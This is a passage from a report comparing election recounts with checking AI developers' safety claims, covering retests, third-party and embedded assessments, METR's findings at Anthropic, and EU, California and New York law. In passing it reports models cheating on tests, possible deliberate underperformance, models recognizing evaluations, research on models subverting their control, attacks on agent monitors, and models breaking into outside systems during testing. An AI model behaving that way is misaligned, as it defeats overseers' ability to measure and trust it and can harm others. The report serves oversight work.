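One type of safety claim does resemble an election result. A developer may write that its policy does not require extra safeguards because its model scored below 100 on the announced test. A developer that used a different procedure does not have the score this claim depends on, so the strict approach is reasonable here. A test that fails to meet the policy might still provide good evidence that the model is harmless.

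### Testing again

A by-election can't repeat the original election. The *Opitz* majority quoted the law professor Steven Huefner, who wrote that a new election "can never be run on a clean slate", because different voters with different information will decide it. And because the ballot is secret, a court can't ask voters how they voted the first time. But a developer that has kept a copy of its model can run the same model again months later. It can therefore test the original claim again, which makes a retest the natural remedy when a fault puts that claim in doubt.

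To correct for the broken tool, staff repair it, run the 10 spoiled tasks once and add any successes to the 92. The other 190 results can stay.

Weak elicitation calls for a larger retest, which should repeat either all 200 tasks or the 108 failures under both the old token limit and a higher one, so that the results can be compared. Repeating only the failures at the higher limit would save money, but it could only raise the score, because the model would keep its earlier successes. Suppose, as in the earlier variation, that the model always solves 80 tasks and has an even chance on each of 24 others. About 12 of those 24 would be among the failures, and repeating them at the old limit would turn about 6 into successes, which would use up most of the margin even if the higher limit made no difference.

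At 50 million tokens per task, retesting all 200 tasks could use 10 billion tokens. Repeating a random 33 of the 108 failures first, the sample size worked out earlier, can show whether the full retest is necessary.

Before a retest, the parties have to agree on the number of runs and which result will count, or the developer could keep retesting until it got a low score. They also need to confirm that they are retesting the same model. If the fault was that the model recognized the test, a retest does little to fix it unless the test has changed, because the model may recognize it again.

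A declared winner keeps the seat while a contest continues, but the opposite rule is safer for a dangerous ability. The developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold until the retest is finished. Repeating 10 tasks takes far less time than a court case, so the extra safeguards would usually be a small burden if they turned out to be unnecessary.

### A contest without a losing candidate

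Both of the leading Canadian contests began with an incumbent who had narrowly lost a seat and wanted it back. A safety claim has no losing candidate with a similar reason to challenge it. A rival developer might want to expose a fault, but it doesn't have the records, and it makes similar claims that it doesn't want challenged. The people whom a dangerous model might harm generally don't know that they are the ones at risk.

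Losing candidates may search election records for faults too eagerly, but the greater risk with AI developers' safety claims is that nobody searches at all. Someone should therefore be assigned to look for faults, and their pay should not depend on finding none.

### The finality objection

Even so, there are good reasons not to reopen claims easily. The *Opitz* majority accepted that irregularities occur in virtually every election and that courts can't demand perfect certainty. It also warned that annulling elections lightly would enlarge the "margin of litigation", the range of close results that lead to lawsuits. AI tests have at least as many faults, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. If every fault reopened every claim that relied on the test, no claim would stay settled, and assessors would spend their time on old models while new ones went unexamined.

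The effect on disclosure could be worse. If challenges succeed easily, careful developers will be penalized for their openness, because a developer that publishes its token limits, its excluded tasks and every departure from its plan gives critics far more to challenge than one that publishes a single reassuring sentence.

Comparing each fault with the margin removes much of this difficulty. A fault that spoiled 5 tasks can't overturn a claim with a margin of 8, and a claim with a margin of 60 can still hold despite quite serious mistakes. Justice Jamal gave much the same reply to the dissent in Terrebonne. The dissent's concern is still reasonable for very close results, but an AI developer, unlike the voters in a district, can avoid a close result. If it adds the safeguards once its model solves 80 tasks, it will seldom have to argue about whether the true total was 92 or 100.

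A successful challenge need not force the developer to withdraw the claim. The *Opitz* majority described annulment as the ultimate consequence of breaking the election rules and noted milder ones, including an investigation or an agreement to comply. For an AI claim, a fault smaller than the margin might require only a published correction, while a larger one might require a retest. The developer would have to withdraw the claim if the model reached the threshold on the retest or if the developer refused to retest.

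Finality also matters less for a safety claim than for an election. Parliament can't work without knowing who its members are, but nobody benefits from a permanent mistaken belief that a model is harmless. New evidence can emerge long after a release. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, some abilities may become affordable to elicit. A 30-day deadline like the one for irregularities in Part 20 would exclude that evidence. A better rule would let anyone reopen a claim with new evidence, but not by repeating an old complaint.

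To address the disclosure problem, a rule should leave developers better off reporting a fault than hiding it. A developer that reports a broken tool could rely on a reasonable estimate of the damage while it repeats the affected tasks. If an assessor finds a concealed fault, the assessor would count every failure on the affected tasks as a success until a retest proved otherwise. Such a rule encourages disclosure only if the developer thinks someone might find the fault anyway.

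## What outside assessors are allowed to examine

Besides recounts and contests, the Canada Elections Act provides for an audit of whether officers at the polls followed their procedures, even when nobody complains about a result. The auditor cannot change a vote total or annul an election. AI developers have also begun to let outsiders examine their procedures, though the developers largely set the terms.

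### An audit that overturns no election

Section 164.1 of the Canada Elections Act requires the Chief Electoral Officer to hire an outside auditor for every general election and by-election. The auditor reports on whether officers at the polls properly carried out their duties, such as checking voters' identity and registering people who were not on the list. Under section 533, the Chief Electoral Officer must publish the auditor's conclusions in the same report as the vote totals for each polling division. That report is due "without delay" after a general election and within 90 days after a by-election.

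Parliament added the audit in 2014, after a review that grew out of the Etobicoke Centre dispute. Elections Canada had asked Harry Neufeld, a former chief electoral officer of British Columbia, to find out how often officers made the kind of mistake at issue there. Neufeld's *Compliance Review* (2013) sampled polling-station records from the 2011 general election. Officers had made serious errors in 12 percent of election-day registrations and in 42 percent of cases in which one voter vouched for another. Few voters need either procedure, so the rate across all election-day voting was about 1.3 percent, but that was still more than 165,000 cases, an average of over 500 in each of the 308 districts.

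Under the strict approach that the Supreme Court rejected, every serious error would have cancelled a vote, so a winner in an average district would have needed a margin of more than 500 votes to be safe.

A national error rate can't decide a contest, because it does not show how many errors occurred in a particular district or whether the voters concerned were entitled to vote. But it can reveal a problem that contests would miss, because candidates rarely contest an election that someone won by 20,000 votes. When officers get a procedure wrong 42 percent of the time, the procedure is probably too hard to follow, and the agency can simplify it before the next election. The audit covers only officers' work with voters at the polls, so it would not have caught the wrong postal code on the Terrebonne envelopes.

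People can also easily read too much into an audit, as happened with Neufeld's figures. In 2014 the government cited them in support of its plan to abolish vouching, and Neufeld objected that he had found officials' mistakes rather than voter fraud.

### Findings without an opinion

Accountants offer both a narrow check and a broad one, under separate professional standards. The narrow check is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, governed by the international standard ISRS 4400. The client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results of each without giving an opinion. The broad check is an assurance engagement, in which the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the client's statement is correct. The opinion can offer reasonable assurance, as in an ordinary financial audit, or limited assurance, in which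 the accountant does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the statement was wrong.

For the invented test of 200 dangerous tasks, on which the developer reported 92 successes, the two products would differ roughly as follows.

| | Agreed-upon procedures | Assurance engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The client, with the accountant's agreement | The accountant |
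| When the work ends | When the accountant has finished the list | When the accountant has enough evidence |
| What the reader gets | "We counted 92 passes in a table of 200 lines" | An opinion on whether the developer measured and reported the score properly |

The narrow product is cheaper because the list limits the work. If the only step on the list is to count the passes, the accountant is finished after counting 92, even if the table looks odd. The accountant also takes on less liability. The client accepts responsibility for choosing steps that suit the purpose, so the accountant is mainly responsible for carrying them out carefully and reporting them accurately. An accountant who gives an opinion is also responsible for having looked in the right places, and may be sued if the opinion turns out to be poorly supported.

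Readers can easily miss the difference, because both reports come on an accounting firm's letterhead, and a developer could announce after either one that an independent firm had checked its results. To guard against this, the standard requires the accountant to state that the engagement gives no assurance and that further steps might have revealed other matters, but a press release can omit those statements.

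There is still a reasonable case for the narrow product. A bank that wants to know only whether a borrower's list of unpaid invoices matches the ledger does not need an opinion on the whole business. The weakness is that the client chooses the steps. In a Canadian recount, neither candidate can remove an inconvenient step, because Parliament set out the procedure in Schedule 4. A recomputation of an AI developer's score would be more informative if someone other than the developer had also fixed the steps in advance, including counting the developer's runs.

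### Confirming a test or replacing it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member AI developers use outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines the developer's own testing. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the model by other methods, which may include trying to break through its safeguards. Developers also hire outsiders simply to supply expertise or extra staff.

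Confirmation takes three forms. Assessors can run the developer's tests again (replication testing), read a test's design to judge whether it measures what the developer thinks it does (methodology review), or trace the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion (holistic review). In this report's terms, replication testing is a rerun and the other two are forms of process review. None of the three recomputes results from stored records, which is the check closest to a recount.

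A methodology review can expose faults that rerunning the test would not. The Forum gives the example of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A reviewer would ask whether success shows an ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Similarly, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. But a reviewer who reads only the design will not notice a tool that broke during the run. Replication can reveal such errors if the assessor gets a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and grading rules, which the Forum acknowledges is often difficult.

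The Forum suggests that replication should focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the threshold. This saves effort and resembles comparing a fault with the margin in a contested election, but here the margin comes from the developer's own test. If a low token limit makes a capable model score 20 out of 200, the model appears far from danger and gets the lightest check. An assessor should therefore review the method at least briefly before accepting that the margin is wide.

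A robustness assessment avoids this dependence because the assessor chooses the test. But if an outsider's results differ from the developer's, as Epoch AI's did from OpenAI's for o3, somebody still has to examine both tests to find out why.

### Checking whether a developer kept its promises

The nearest equivalent to Canada's section 164.1 audit is a compliance review. Aidan Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), propose that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework, the policy that contains its thresholds and promised safeguards. They describe three versions (minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive), which differ in who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how much is made public, and how the findings affect later decisions.

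Such a review could catch a developer that promised to test every model before release and skipped one. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to encourage compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that reviews take money and staff time, can damage a developer's reputation, and give one more organization access to secrets. Attackers have targeted at least one assessor. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

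A compliance review also doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with weak or vague promises can keep all of them and pass. Canada's auditor has a similarly limited role, checking whether officers followed the Act but not whether the Act's rules keep ineligible people from voting. But the legislature writes those rules, whereas an AI developer writes its own and can revise them.

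### Four levels of assurance

Accountants label an opinion as reasonable or limited assurance to tell readers how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on the developer's word.

Level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies relatively heavily on information from the company. The auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, such as whether one model's safeguards work. They recommend Level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general.

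At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risk across the company. The audit might cover how staff use unreleased models and how managers decide what is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

Levels 3 and 4 would require the auditor to assume even less. At level 4, the auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organizationally, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to change that. This work would presumably include the methods for proving a score without opening the records.

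The scale implies that nobody can currently certify that an AI developer's safety claims are true. An auditor at level 1 or 2 may find no deception but cannot rule it out. A recount judge, by contrast, does not have to trust the candidates for the facts, because the judge has custody of the ballots.

An opinion can also go out of date, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit, whereas a certified election result stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they no longer do. They also propose waiting periods before people can move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

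### Assurances behind a measured score

An outsider's measurements usually still depend partly on the developer. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits two things with making the results more trustworthy. One was an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The other was an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its findings from monitoring the model were not misleading.

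An assessor who relies on a model's written reasoning to rule out deliberate failure needs to know whether training ever penalized that reasoning, as it did by accident in Google's case. The transcripts can't settle this, so an outsider with no access to the training system has to ask the developer. METR could read the model's reasoning, but it had to rely on OpenAI for answers about the training.

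A developer's staff can answer an assessor honestly and still be wrong. If an assessor had asked Anthropic about accidents of this kind before the company noticed its own, its staff could have sincerely said that none had happened. An assurance can't be more reliable than the developer's knowledge of its own systems, so an assessor should also ask how staff know the answer.

Readers of METR's GPT-5 report could not fully judge the assurances for themselves. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version left out some details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato added that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

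In later reviews, METR examined the developer's argument as well as the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without redactions. Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible", a claim that no score could establish alone. When METR reviewed the same kind of report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also assessed the redactions. Its criteria included how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for removing it (METR, 2026).

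A review of another Anthropic report two months later shows that correct figures can be weak evidence. Anthropic had cited survey figures to argue that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the figures provided little evidence for this, because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anyone with the responses could have recomputed the figures and found no error. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took into account Anthropic's planned changes to its public report.

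### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the most serious dangers may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, concluded that assessors need to work inside the company with an employee's access. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

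On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work.

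Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic therefore cannot bury an unfavorable conclusion, as it could with a veto, but it can withhold the evidence that would persuade a skeptic.

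Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes, the AI company Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about a similar role, and its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

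Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, while METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation. If the team wants to be invited back, it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if nobody mentions it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing the arrangement would do it less financial harm than losing a large client would do an accountant. But without access, METR could not do this part of its work.

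### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 that his company would also give outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They are to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the aims their makers intended). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

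Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Its staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may also run some of its own tests.

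This is enough for a substantial process review, but OpenAI sets the limits. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

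Transluce will publish its requests, which of them OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too many. The list of refusals also shows readers what Transluce could not examine. A report that found no problems would deserve more confidence if OpenAI had declined two of forty requests than if it had declined twenty, depending on which requests they were.

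The most important restriction is that Transluce may examine at least one model OpenAI has not released but cannot publish results about it. If Apollo is right that serious dangers can arise during internal use, this keeps the public from seeing results about the models that most need an outside check. The committee, which is outside OpenAI's management, will receive the complete findings. But its members belong to the organization under review, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether they acted on a warning.

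Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own training or control, or that of their successors. They will ask whether training gives models an incentive to do this, whether tests can bring the behavior out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects every conclusion that relies on a model's written reasoning. Apollo, too, has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

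Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but judged that the pilots fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of the pledge.

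### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest results of deep access so far, which METR published on November 5, 2026, concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied information from August 12 to October 29, so most of the work came before the October announcement. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records and ran no tests of its own.

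METR did something close to a recomputation. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

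The public statement was therefore arithmetically correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the 1.5 percent gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who checked only whether the number was below 2 would have approved Anthropic's wording.

METR also examined how the choice of method affects such estimates, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below, all from Brinsa, measure somewhat different things, but together they show that the second decimal place of 1.97 means little.

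| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores after October 2025 | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Rates that would not have surprised METR for October 2026 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic staff's average estimate of their own productivity gain | About 12 |

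The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the larger uncertainty about which assumptions to use, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The last figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. It also measures something different, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

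Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached that conclusion with access to the private report and extensive other data, and could not have reached it by recomputing the public figures.

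### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

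Readers had lost much less to earlier redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR's conclusions did not depend on important information that the companies had redacted. The difference in November probably has more to do with the subject than with any change of attitude at Anthropic. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is usually more commercially valuable than evidence about a model's misbehavior.

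Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing the details might increase the risk METR was assessing. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

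Even with deep access, therefore, the public must still take someone's word, though now it is partly METR's instead of only the developer's. This is an improvement because METR does not profit from the model, but METR can also make mistakes, and its own team was not unanimous. A second assessor with the same access could recompute METR's estimates and challenge its assumptions in private, as an appeal court can reread a sealed file. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive complete reports while the public gets a summary. That would help if at least one of those readers knew enough to disagree with the auditor and had nothing to gain from agreeing.

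Vulnerabilities in a monitoring system are easier to make public than some other findings, because they don't depend on a contested estimate and the company can confirm and fix them. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A three-week search that found none would have proved much less about the system's security.

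### Whether there is a claim to check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks outside evaluators have a valuable part to play but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants can audit a company's profit because their profession has agreed on what profit is. Cotra argues that AI developers don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. In her view, the field cannot develop standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders can't inspect.

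METR's work at Anthropic partly counters her argument. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a definite enough claim for an outsider to examine, and METR showed that it gave readers a misleading impression. But METR's estimates varied widely with its assumptions, and the evidence that might have let other researchers narrow the range stayed private, both of which support her. Embedded assessors can still report what they saw and what the company refused to show them. To give the kind of opinion that accountants give, assessors would first have to agree with developers on what they are measuring, which will be hard while most of the evidence is visible only to people working inside the company.

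## What laws let authorities check

Transluce has to ask OpenAI for each extra document, and OpenAI can refuse. A public authority is in a stronger position if a law lets it compel an answer. How far such a law reaches depends on whether the authority can compare a published safety claim with the developer's records, demand those records, run its own test, and examine how the developer conducted its tests. It also depends on what the authority can order if the claim fails.

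The European Union's AI Act gives strong answers to all five. California and New York rely mainly on what developers publish about themselves.

| Can the authority... | European Union | California, and New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a claim with the records? | Yes, once it has requested them | Only by investigating a suspected violation |
| Demand the records? | Yes, with fines for misleading answers | Through the attorney general's ordinary subpoena powers |
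| Run its own test? | Yes, on certain conditions | No |
| Examine how the developer tested? | Yes | Mostly from the developer's own summaries |
| Act if the claim fails? | Yes, up to withdrawing the model, plus fines | Sue for a civil penalty |

### Method and results in the European Union

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and further duties for the most capable models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", which must cover the criteria and metrics. A file containing only a score does not meet these requirements, even if the score is correct.

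The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. In each request, it must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power seems broad enough to cover a table of grades, the transcripts behind it and a log of every run, if the Commission can explain why it needs them.

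The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, sets out in more detail how a provider can comply. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, the provider of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a Model Report around the time of release. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe the tasks, the scoring and "how the model was elicited". The public gets at most a summary, but the Office can compare a claim in a system card with a much fuller account of the test behind it.

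The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show what a task looked like, but far too few to check a score. Suppose that 8 of the 108 reported failures in the invented 200-task test were really successes, enough to reach the threshold. Five random transcripts would include at least one of these 8 only about 19% of the time. The Office would need 62 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets the Office obtain a "sufficiently large" number of samples, but only if it requests them.

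### When the Commission may run its own test

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office may do this either to assess compliance, if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before requesting access to the model, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

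Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't obstruct a test by slowing the model down. It can also have the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep their tasks private.

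With that access, the Commission could rerun the developer's test or run a harder one with better tools. It could also compare the released model with the version the developer tested. It would still have to request the log under Article 91 to learn about discarded runs.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Still, the Commission may have trouble finding experts who are both skilled and unconnected, because the people who know most about testing these models often work under agreements with the companies that build them, as Apollo Research does with OpenAI.

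Staffing also limits what authorities can check. When the powers began on August 2, 2026, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized an open letter to EU leaders from that November, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results.

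### What the Commission can order

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so bad records alone are not enough. For a restriction or a recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

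In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes.

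So far the Commission has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty providers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). That is nearly one provider for each member of the evaluation unit.

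In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Besides the break-ins, the requests covered external evaluation, according to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

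Formal proceedings may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports a Commission spokesperson's statement that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The companies have a serious legal defense, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc also reports the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the powers extend.

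That dispute matters less for checking safety claims about released models. Once a model is on the market, Article 53 expressly requires the developer to document how it tested the model, including before release. If a company uses a model only internally, the exemption could prevent the Commission from examining either the model or its test records.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the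 risks from models they use internally.

The statute requires developers to report the method as well as the result, but a summary of each is enough. It does not require them to keep transcripts, and no state office may test a model. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general can subpoena a developer's records in an investigation, as with any business. However, the attorney general first needs a reason to investigate, and a short summary may not provide one.

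New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. Hochul signed on the condition that lawmakers replace most of the text with wording close to California's, and the amended act dropped this requirement. That was a loss, because assessors can't recompute a test's results or properly repeat the test if nobody kept the details. The amended act does create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

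### Correct scores that mislead

In both states, the most useful provision for checking a safety claim is the ban on false statements. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. In New York, too, the attorney general can sue over false statements.

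The word "misleading" extends the ban to claims whose numbers are all correct. Suppose the developer in the 200-task example runs its test five times, and the model solves 92, 97, 100, 103 and 108 tasks. The developer publishes only the sentence "Our model solved 92 of 200 tasks, below our threshold of 100." That sentence is true, and a recount would confirm the 92. But the average of the five runs is 100, and three of the five reached the threshold. A reader would reasonably conclude that the model is below the danger threshold, when, going by the developer's own records, it probably isn't.

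A California court could well call that sentence materially misleading, because the omitted runs bear directly on whether the model needs extra safeguards. The developer's best defense would be good faith, which fails if staff knowingly chose the lowest score. If they sincerely believed that a bug had inflated the other four scores, they acted in good faith, and the court would have to ask whether that belief was reasonable. It could ask whether anyone had looked for the bug, and whether staff had ever suspected one when a score came out low.

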